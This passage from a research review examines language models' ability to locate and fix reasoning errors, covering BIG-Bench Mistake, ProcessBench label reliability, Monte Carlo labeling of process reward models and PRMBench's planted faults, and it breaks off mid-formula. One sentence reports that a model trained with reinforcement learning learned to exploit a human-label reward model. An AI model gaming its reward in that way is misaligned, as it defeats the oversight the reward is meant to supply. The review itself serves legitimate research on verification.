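3. PaLM 2 receives the steps before the mistake and writes the next step again, in eight versions. The temperature is now 1, which makes the output more varied.
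4. A program picks a version that differs from the original step.
5. PaLM 2 continues from the new step to an answer, at temperature 0 again.

The prompt does not mention a mistake. In the sorting example, PaLM 2 would keep Thoughts 1 to 3 and write a new Thought 4. For comparison, the researchers also ran the procedure from a random location:

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers broken: true location | Right answers broken: random location |
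|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Retrying from the true location of the mistake fixed roughly two to three times as many wrong answers as retrying from a random step. Random retries still fixed a substantial number, partly because a random guess often hits the right step in a short solution and partly because any second attempt may succeed. The advantage of the true location was largest on the long Dyck solutions.

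Backtracking broke some right answers even when the model was given the true location of the mistake. These solutions had reached the right answer despite a real mistake, as in the sorting example, and a new attempt could reach a wrong one. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the model was already right. If a share *a* of its answers is right, and backtracking fixes a share *g* of the wrong ones and breaks a share *l* of the right ones, the new accuracy is *a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*g*. For shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that an accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, while 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even accuracy is *g*/(*g* + *l*), which is about 87% for shuffled objects and 68% for word sorting. The estimates of *l* are uncertain, since the 11.1% for word sorting is five solutions out of 45.

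In practice nobody has the labels, so the researchers simulated imperfect checkers that gave the true location some of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers broken once the checker was right about 60–70% of the time. They then trained a real one, a smaller PaLM 2 model called Otter, to judge single steps. It learned from four of the tasks and took its test on the fifth, for each task in turn:

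| Task left out of training | Trained Otter | Prompted PaLM 2 Unicorn |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3% | 11.7% |
| Shuffled objects | 37.7% | 18.0% |
| Logical deduction | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Arithmetic | 26.0% | 22.0% |
| Dyck languages | 33.6% | 11.0% |

Otter did better than the larger model on four of five tasks, so some skill at finding mistakes carries over to unfamiliar tasks. But its accuracy was well below 60%, and GPT-4 beat it on every task when asked for a yes or no on each step.

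### Does self-correction fail because finding fails?

Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction. Their experiment shows that giving a model the location of a mistake helps it correct the answer, but not that the repair is then easy. Even with the true location, backtracking left 56% to 82% of the wrong answers wrong. PaLM 2 also often repeated the faulty step exactly, so the procedure asks for eight versions.

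Backtracking also removes the faulty text, so it gives the model more than the location of the mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) find its success unsurprising, since continuing from a correct beginning takes the same ability as writing the original solution. The task is different when the old solution stays in the prompt and the model receives a hint. In one such test, from *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini fixed 11.4% of its wrong solutions on the first attempt when the hints marked suspect words, and 8.9% when they marked whole paragraphs.

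Li (2026) argues in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that finding errors and fixing them are largely independent. On grade-school problems, GPT-3.5 recognized 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong and fixed 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10.1% and fixed 29.1%. The recognition rates are hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. A model can also fix an error it never noticed by solving the problem again.

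Li also reports that hints about the error's location hurt all three models tested. Repair rates fell for GPT-3.5 (from 26.8% to 15.5%) and Claude 3 Haiku (from 29.1% to 12.8%), but DeepSeek's rose from 5 of 30 errors to 8 of 30. The hints came from the models' own guesses, so the falls may show only that a wrong location makes repair less likely, which would agree with Tyen and colleagues.

Two papers give better evidence against a simple bottleneck. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) trained models to notice and correct planted errors, but the models often repeated the original mistake even after catching it. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to locate the first error even when given a correct reference solution, because its steps need not match those of the flawed one. Giving them a corrected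 version of the flawed solution helped substantially. Locating a mistake may thus depend on knowing what the correct step would have been.

Models also tend to correct a mistake less often when it appears to be their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which this rate is lower for the model's own errors. For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time with the user's error and 28.4% with its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28.4/80 = 64.5%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was also 64.5%. On tasks outside mathematics, including some from BIG-Bench Mistake, it was 62.8%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models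 could often fix errors they would otherwise have left alone.

Most of the errors Tsui tested were not the tested model's own. When Tsui presented natural errors that a model had made and not corrected as the user's, the model caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Misplaced trust in its own text therefore explains at least that share of the missed errors. The model may have been unable to see the rest, so the 2023 explanation could still hold for those.

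### Reasoning models on the same test

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* reran BIG-Bench Mistake with models trained to reason at length before they answer. The scores are the percentage of solutions judged exactly right:

| Model | Word sorting | Shuffled objects | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Dyck languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 result) | 35.0 | 62.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 17.1 | 39.8 |
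| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (no long reasoning) | 2.8 | 82.9 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 15.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50.8 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 38.1 | 65.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 53.2 | 94.6 | 66.9 | 90.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o3 | 64.3 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The claim in the 2023 paper's title, that language models cannot find reasoning errors, no longer holds for these tasks. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the progress, because GPT-4's row uses its weakest prompting method. o3 leads that row by about 44 points, but it leads GPT-4's best average, 52.87, by about 31. The two Qwen3 models are a closer comparison, and the reasoning version gains most on word sorting, Dyck languages and logical deduction. On arithmetic, six models of quite different sizes score between 90% and 91.4%. Part of the reason could be that at least 17 wrong answers have no labeled mistake,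 so a model that found a real error in one of them would be marked wrong.

Reasoning models also recover from mistakes partway through their reasoning. The same researchers inserted wrong steps into a model's reasoning and let it continue. After five insertions on logic puzzles, eight of nine models still reached the right answer at least 84.9% of the time, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so 45.6% of the time. All the models had solved these puzzles before, which makes recovery easier. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4%.

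Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models and attributed the difference to training data. Phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" are almost absent from ordinary training conversations, but the typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens of them. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

### Models that locate their own errors

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues revisited backtracking in 2026 without the labels. In their method, Thought-ICS, a model writes one complete thought at a time and marks where it ends. If the answer is wrong, the model identifies the first faulty thought. The system then deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from there. The researchers tested eight open models, from 3 to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and commonsense questions.

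A location counted as good if it left a "clean prefix", a beginning with no error in it. Models gave good locations 60–80% of the time when they wrote separate thoughts, and 30–45% of the time when they wrote freely and had to quote the faulty passage. These rates are not comparable with error accuracy, because a model that names a step before the first error also leaves a clean prefix. The reference locations came from three other language models, which all agreed in only 51% of cases.

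A clean prefix made a successful repair two to four times as likely, although the average difference was only about five percentage points. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20–40%. Some of this gain comes from repeated guessing. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a model told that its choice is wrong can try another, and the smallest model's accuracy rose from 20% to 63%. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may come from structured resampling rather than genuine self-correction.

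Without the outside signal, the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer needed correcting, and they broke more than they fixed:

| How the model decides to try again | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One check says the answer is wrong | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks does | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine checks do | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine checks do | 6.0% | 3.5% |

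To fix this, the researchers restored the original answer whenever the process ended in doubt, for example when a model judged its answer wrong but could find no faulty step. This version scored an average of 53.5% over all models and tasks, against 45.7% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Writing one thought at a time had already raised the average to 52.2% before any correction, so self-correction added only 1.3 points.

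An error's location may be more useful in training, where a stored answer key shows which solutions failed. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta and colleagues had the model name the first faulty thought in a failed solution and write four new continuations from just before it. Training then rewarded the continuations that did better than the others and left the shared beginning alone. This method had the best average on seven of ten benchmarks for one model and six of ten for another, compared with methods including ordinary reinforcement learning and resets to a random thought. On a set of coding problems, it learned two to three times as fast as either of those. But on olympiad problems, the kind it trained on, the larger model's score fell from 26.0% before training to 25.5% after.

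Other training methods also involve finding the first faulty step. *Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) prompts for the earliest step where a failed attempt goes wrong, along with an alternative. In *InT* (2026), the model also writes a replacement for the faulty step, working from a reference solution. The replacements are less useful without that solution.

Samanta and colleagues name the quality of the chosen location as the current bottleneck for these methods. When they checked their trained coding model against Claude Opus 4.5, about half of the model's chosen locations came at or before the first error, and the rest came too late. At least one of four new continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the location was early enough and in 16.3% when it was too late. Even when the location was early enough, all four continuations failed about 70% of the time.

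## Natural errors labelled by experts: ProcessBench

BIG-Bench Mistake used a single generator and puzzles whose errors are hard to dispute. ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team published in December 2024, collects solutions to mathematics problems from twelve generators. Many of the problems are so hard that the experts who labeled the errors often disagreed. ProcessBench has become the usual test for PRMs, so the quality of its labels affects much of what researchers believe about checkers.

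### Building the test set

ProcessBench takes its problems from the test sets of four public datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. For the two olympiad sources, ProcessBench leaves out four models with low accuracy.

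After Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had divided the solutions into steps of similar size, labeling went as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares each final answer with the reference answer.
2. The researchers sample equal numbers of right and wrong answers: 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three sources.
3. Three experts read each solution and name the first faulty step, or report that there is none.
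4. If they disagree, a fourth expert reads it, and then a fifth if necessary, until three have given the same verdict.
5. If no verdict has three votes after five readers, the researchers discard the solution.

The experts had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and had passed an exam for the job, but they hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem, which slowed them down and lowered the quality of their work. The researchers therefore gave them the reference solutions, but still told them to check every step. The critic models being tested are given only the problem and the solution under review.

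| Source | Flawed solutions | Flawless solutions | First three experts agreed (flawed) | First three experts agreed (flawless) | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

### How far to trust the labels

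The experts agreed less often as the problems got harder. They also agreed less often on flawed solutions, partly because an error can be in any of several steps, while a flawless solution has only one possible label. On the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts agreed 47.8% of the time, and 26.6% of these solutions needed a fifth expert.

These rates cover only the solutions kept in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they annotated, nearly all for lack of agreement. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the kept solutions, or about 46% of all those annotated.

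A label can be right even when only three of five experts agree on it, but the experts did sometimes miss errors. In under 1% of cases, mostly olympiad problems, they found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. The researchers discarded these solutions too. This check can't catch missed errors in solutions with right answers, so some of the olympiad solutions labeled flawless probably contain errors. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that labels may be wrong, especially on the olympiad problems, and that discarding disputed solutions may have removed the hardest problems.

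Wrong labels limit the score any checker can reach. Suppose that 10% of the labels on flawed solutions point to the wrong step and that 3% of the solutions labelled flawless contain an error. A perfect checker would then have an error accuracy of 90%, a clean accuracy of 97% and an F1 of about 93.

Nobody has measured the true rates, but we can estimate from the agreement figures how well a single expert would score as a checker. When three of four experts agreed, a vote picked at random matches the label 75% of the time, and when three of five agreed, 60%. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, this gives 47.8% + 0.75 × 25.6% + 0.6 × 26.6%, or about 83%. The same calculation gives about 94% on the flawless ones, for an F1 of 88. For the four sources from easiest to hardest, the F1 is about 94, 92, 90 and 88, an average of 91. This estimate is too high, because each vote helped to decide the label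 it is compared with. A checker could still beat it, since a majority is usually more reliable than one person, but above about 90 it would be hard to tell whether a higher score meant better checking or closer agreement with the experts' habits.

No re-annotation of ProcessBench appears to exist. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a checker on labels from Lean, a language in which a program can verify proofs. These labels mark the first unjustified step, a stricter standard than ProcessBench's, so the LeanPRM team expects its checker to flag true but unjustified steps that the experts accepted. Over three successive checkpoints, the number of flags before the labeled step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The team thinks the difference in standards explains most of the checker's shortfall on ProcessBench. An audit of the early flags could settle this, but the team has not done one.

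Another possible explanation is that the checker learned to reject sound steps because its training data labelled some of them "incorrect". In one of the team's own examples, a step uses the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it gets that label because the Lean translation names a library result in the wrong form.

Scores can also be too high because only the step number counts. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a critic identified the faulty step in a solution to a handshake-counting problem, but gave 22 as the corrected answer instead of 12. The paper's evaluation therefore also requires a correction that leads to a valid solution.

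### Right answers with wrong steps

Among solutions with right final answers, the experts found a faulty step in 7 of 200 for GSM8K, 94 of 500 for MATH, 161 of 500 for OlympiadBench and 259 of 500, just over half, for Omni-MATH, the hardest source. The rate rose with difficulty for every generator, and none stood out as much worse than the others. Zhang and colleagues, also at Qwen, found the same rise when people checked a separate sample of solutions with right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

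The percentages describe open models from 2024 and can't be taken as rates for current ones. They also depend on how strictly the experts read the solutions and which solutions were kept. The pattern matters more than the exact figures because many training methods use the final answer as evidence about the steps. For example, reinforcement learning on final answers would have rewarded all 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

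### Why Monte Carlo labels fail on hard problems

Monte Carlo labeling, which supplied the training data for Math-Shepherd and many later PRMs, depends on the same assumption. If right answers often follow wrong steps, it will label many wrong steps as good (false positives). It can also label sound steps as bad when the continuations fail for some later reason (false negatives).

Hard problems make both kinds of error more common. The usual hard label uses eight continuations per step and counts the step as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the wrong step is marked correct 57% of the time. If a problem is so hard that each continuation from a sound step succeeds only 5% of the time, the sound step is marked wrong 66% of the time. More sampling does not solve the problem, because with 32 continuations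 the sound step would be marked wrong only 19% of the time, but the wrong step would be marked correct 97% of the time.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* confirms the noise by comparing hard labels with human labels on a PRM800K test set. The two matched for only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Larger models did not reliably produce more accurate labels. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters were 63.1% accurate, while those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion were 66.5% accurate.

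Zhang and colleagues traced the effect through to finished PRMs. They trained models of the same size on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench:

| Source of the labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's public data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen's own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
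| A critic's verdicts on the same Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Qwen's Monte Carlo labels gave the best result on grade-school problems, where a right answer is good evidence that the steps are sound. The human labels gave the best results on all the other problems, with the least data. The two Monte Carlo PRMs also failed in opposite ways on OlympiadBench. The one trained on the public data passed 93.8% of flawless solutions but located only 7.4% of errors, while the other passed 41.3% and located 12.7%. This fits another objection from Zheng and colleagues, that Monte Carlo labels depend on the model that writes the continuations and may not carry over to solutions by other models.

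Human labels also have flaws. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that OpenAI selected its PRM800K annotators for at least 75% agreement with reference labels, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. A quarter is the upper limit implied by the hiring threshold, and the real rate could be much lower.

The flaw went unnoticed for some time because Best-of-N rewards it. When Zhang and colleagues used these PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, with Qwen's Monte Carlo PRM doing best (65.9% correct answers on average) and the human-label PRM doing worse (64.9%). A simple majority vote among the eight answers beat both, at 66.2%. Several older PRMs gave their lowest score in a solution to the last step more than 40% of the time. Since the last step usually contains the answer, these PRMs were largely judging the answer.

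### The scores of December 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested six PRMs and a wide range of critics. The table lists a selection, with the F1 for each source and the plain average of the four:

| Checker | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM, undisclosed training | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
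| Zheng and colleagues' own 7B PRM | PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Critic | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critic | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic, reasoning model | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic, reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

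Every checker did worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, and most of the PRMs had the largest drops. The best critics beat all the PRMs, even on GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues explained that critics can reason at length before reaching a verdict, which standard PRMs cannot do, and that most of the PRMs were trained on Monte Carlo labels.

The PRMs and critics also differed in size: the PRMs had at most 8 billion parameters, and the strong critics were much larger. At equal size, the PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5, far ahead of the critics Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (32.6) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (19.9), the model it was trained from. The 2024 results therefore show that large models, especially reasoning models, were better checkers than small PRMs, but not that PRMs are a worse design.

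### Better labels for PRMs

A month later, Zhang and colleagues released PRMs that closed much of the gap. Their method, consensus filtering, locates the first error in each solution twice, once by Monte Carlo sampling and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read the steps as a critic. The solution stays in the training set only if the two locations match. In an experiment with 860,000 samples, filtering kept only about 40%, yet a PRM trained on those was about as good as one trained on the critic's labels for all of them. The likely reason is that the two methods make different mistakes, so they rarely agree on the same wrong step. Monte Carlo sampling can miss an error when a continuation happens to reach the right answer anyway, and the critic can miss one by reading carelessly.

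The resulting PRMs scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The smaller one beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the critic that had helped label its data, which scored 61.2. The gains were largest on the cases where Monte Carlo labels are wrong. Among the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong steps, the Math-Shepherd PRM located the error in 14.7%, the PRM trained on human labels in 28.2%, and the new PRMs in 56.0% and 64.5%.

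Most methods from 2026 aim to get good labels more cheaply, and few of them reach these scores. The noise-aware method starts with 128,000 solutions and Monte Carlo labels. It first removes the credit for continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step in question. It then trains a PRM, replaces each label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set amount, and repeats the training on the revised labels. The average F1 rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second. The final score is about level with that of the 2024 PRM trained on human labels, though the noise-aware method uses no human step labels. If the PRM confidently makes the same error as its labels, the method cannot correct it.

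*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) gives higher scores to steps that move the model toward the correct answer, instead of scoring steps by how often their continuations succeed. On average, the resulting labels beat Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench.

Pisano and Navigli avoid judgment altogether by generating steps from planning problems, such as rearranging stacked blocks or moving cargo between cities. A program called a planner knows which moves are possible and which lead to the goal, so it can grade any move exactly. An impossible move gets 0, a move that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25, one that must later be undone gets 0.5, a valid but wasteful move gets 0.75 and an optimal one gets 1. The researchers turned about 985,000 such moves from 11 kinds of puzzle into sentences and mixed them with existing training data:

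| Existing training data | Average F1 without planning steps | Average F1 with planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 |
| PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen's 7B PRM, trained further | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The planning steps helped most where the original labels were worst, and made no real difference to the strongest PRM. Their grades are exact, but they measure progress toward a goal as well as correctness, whereas ProcessBench does not count a valid detour as an error. A simpler change helped the PRM trained on PRM800K more than the planning data did. Training it to predict a graded score, with "neutral" steps in the middle, raised its average from 56.5 to 60.6. However, much of the change was a greater tendency to flag errors. On OlympiadBench, the PRM with both changes located 51.7% of errors, up from 35.7%, but passed only 53.1% of flawless solutions, down from 87.3%.

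Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a process reward model (PRM) without step labels or an answer key. They place a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the faulty step, then score that location by the probability a language model gives to those signs. If the model gives the plus signs of a four-step solution probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60, a first error at the third step scores 0.98 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.30), or about 0.65, while no error scores about 0.17. The researchers score many solutions in one long sequence, so that each judgment can draw on the others, and train the PRM to choose the locations with the best joint score. They had to correct for the fact that the joint score could be high merely because every solution had the same label.

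Their PRM averages about 48 on ProcessBench, against 37 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that it may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors, but argue that this matters less than it seems. When used to pick the best of eight solutions, it chose a correct one 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.6% for Qwen's 7B PRM and 60.4% for Math-Shepherd's. In reinforcement learning, a PRM trained on human labels from the same data soon failed as a reward because the model being trained learned to exploit it. The unsupervised PRM remained usable as a reward throughout training for two of three models.

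The Best-of-8 result is weak support for the argument. Two PRMs whose ProcessBench scores differ by 42 points were only 0.2 points apart on Best-of-8, so the test could hardly have detected a difference in checking ability. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 3.4 points between the same two PRMs on a wider set of problems. The reinforcement learning result is more interesting, because a reward has to hold up when training pushes the model to exploit its weaknesses, and ProcessBench does not test for that.

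The other recent improvement is that some newer PRMs, like the critics, write an analysis of each step before they judge it. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, list average scores of 70.4 for R-PRM and 74.3 for GenPRM, both 7B models, and 75.8 for their own 14B model. GPRM also takes its earlier verdicts and the rest of the solution as input. It checks whether each step follows from what came before, holds up in later steps, is correct in itself and helps solve the problem. In the team's analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of errors placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

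Qwen's 72B PRM falls from 87.3 on GSM8K to 71.1 on the harder Omni-MATH, while GenPRM and GPRM score about the same on both. GenPRM scores 73.7 and 73.8, and GPRM's 14B model scores 74.7 and 75.3. R-PRM falls from 80.7 to 60.1, so writing an analysis does not by itself prevent the drop. Qwen's 72B PRM, from January 2025, still has the highest average of any PRM here. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also ranks a Qwen PRM first overall, and reports a very low score for a PRM trained on automatically guessed step labels.

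### Scores in 2026

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, ran recent critics and PRMs on ProcessBench and on a new benchmark of their own. LSR-Ben sets the same task for 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. The critics in this table used their extended thinking modes:

| Checker | Kind | ProcessBench F1 | LSR-Ben F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | Critic | 84.4 | 64.4 |
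| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Critic | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Critic | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Critic | 76.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Critic | 73.6 | 32.5 |

No checker in the table reaches the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024. That model was probably not better at mathematics than GPT-5.5, so something other than ability must affect scores at this level. Chance is not a good explanation, because the standard error of a strong checker's average over 3,400 cases is only about 0.6 points.

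The testing procedure matters more. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight attempts, and 52.6 when Sun and colleagues averaged single attempts. The prompt may also have contributed to the difference. This 5.4-point difference is larger than o1-mini's 3.5-point lead over Gemini-3.8-flash, though o1-mini's score came from a single attempt.

Strictness is another possible explanation. On flawed LSR-Ben solutions, with thinking turned off, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the labeled one 41.7% of the time, compared with 24.3% for Gemini-3.8-flash. If GPT-5.5 flags steps as readily on ProcessBench, it loses points whenever it objects to a step the experts accepted, even if the objection is correct. Someone would have to read those objections to tell which are correct.

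ProcessBench still separates weak checkers from good ones, but it no longer separates strong checkers much. Without thinking, Qwen3-4B scores 54.1 and Qwen3-32B scores 65.9, and thinking raises both by more than ten points. With thinking, the 4B model is only 2.9 points behind the 32B model and 10.8 behind Gemini-3.8-flash, compared with 12.9 and 31.9 points on LSR-Ben. A gap of a few points near the top of ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another, particularly if the scores come from different papers.

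The PRMs' high scores also depend on the kind of problem. Qwen's 72B PRM beats Qwen3-32B on ProcessBench but trails it by 8 points on LSR-Ben, and it falls to about 37 on the proofs in Hard2Verify. Sun and colleagues found that the better PRMs tended to overlook errors in science and logic, while critics were more likely to object too early. VersaPRM, one of the few PRMs trained on data outside mathematics, scores 51.5 on ProcessBench and 34.1 on LSR-Ben, ahead of every other PRM except the 72B one.

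Some of the drop on LSR-Ben may come from less reliable labels. Its annotators had bachelor's degrees, and when they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their verdicts. This kept the discard rate to about 15%, half that of ProcessBench, but agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than three experts agreeing independently.

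## Planted errors sorted by kind: PRMBench

ProcessBench shows where a solution first goes wrong but not what kind of mistake it contains. A PRM could be good at catching miscalculations but overlook missing conditions, and its F1 would not reveal this. For PRMBench, published in January 2025, Song and colleagues therefore chose specific kinds of fault and had GPT-4o write each kind into hundreds of correct solutions.

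### From correct solutions to flawed ones

The starting material was PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset of Lightman and colleagues, from which Song and colleagues took only fully correct solutions. The procedure was as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives a problem, its answer, a correct solution and a description of one kind of fault.
2. It changes steps, adds steps or alters the question, so that the solution looks plausible but contains the fault.
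3. It returns the new solution with a list of the faulty steps and a reason.
4. Filtering rules remove output with the wrong structure.
5. Five volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent check a tenth of the cases.

This produced 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty.

The volunteers judged whether each fault was plausible and of the intended kind, and whether the solution differed from the original. Over 92% of the sampled cases passed the first test and over 98% passed the second. If the sample is typical, up to 500 cases in the full set would fail the first test. Neither test covers the list of faulty steps, so the GPT-4o labels that determine every score are largely unchecked.

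Some of these labels are doubtful. GPT-4o's instructions include an example answer in which a solution converts 1,000,000 lire to $1,250 and two added steps, 4 and 7, repeat earlier calculations. The example lists steps 4, 7 and 8 as faulty, but step 8 only states the final answer, in a sentence that also appears in the correct solution.

A case that Song and colleagues use to illustrate the models' failures has a larger labeling problem. The solution correctly reduces a product of cosines to a product of sines, then makes a detour through the formula for a sum of sines. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as faulty, but step 9 states the formula, sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2), which is true. The first false statement is in step 12, which gives the sum as √2 when it is about 1.31. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, lost credit for accepting steps 9, 11 and 14,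 which are all true.

### The nine categories

Song and colleagues sorted the faults into three groups:

| Group | Category | Planted fault | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Steps that add nothing to the solution | 758 |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier point | 758 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts known facts | 757 |
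| Soundness | Step consistency | A step that contradicts another step | 758 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 757 |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A false statement in a very confident tone | 757 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or assumption | 756 |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A subtle change that leaves a statement looking right | 750 |
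| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | None (a different correct solution, by QwQ-32B-Preview) | 165 |

Four of the categories are easier to understand from the paper's own examples:

- **Circular logic.** The problem gives x² − x − 1 = 0 and asks for x³ − 2x + 1. The solution assumes that the value is 2, substitutes x² = x + 1 and declares the assumption confirmed. The answer is right, but the solution starts from what it should derive.
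- **Domain inconsistency.** In the same problem, a step replaces x³ with the cube root of x, citing a property of cubic roots.
- **Missing prerequisite.** The problem is (√(x − 3))² = 5. The solution rewrites the left side as |x − 3| and gets x = 8 and x = −2. It ignores the condition that x must be at least 3 for the square root to exist, which rules out −2.
- **Deception.** The mean value theorem says that a smooth function's average slope between two points equals its actual slope somewhere between them. The problem asks for a proof of the same claim for a function with three components. The claim is false because each component may need a different point, and the original solution gives a counterexample. The planted version states that the theorem extends to such functions and "proves" the claim.

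The categories overlap. The cube-root rule is false, so it could also count as a contradiction of known facts. In the example for confidence, the solution gets $1,250 and then confidently states that a closer look gives $12,500, so its steps also contradict each other. Differences among the four soundness categories therefore mean less than differences between that group and the others.

### PRMScore

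A checker's task in PRMBench is to judge every step. The score combines two F1 values:

PRMScore = w₁ × F1neg + w₂ × F1

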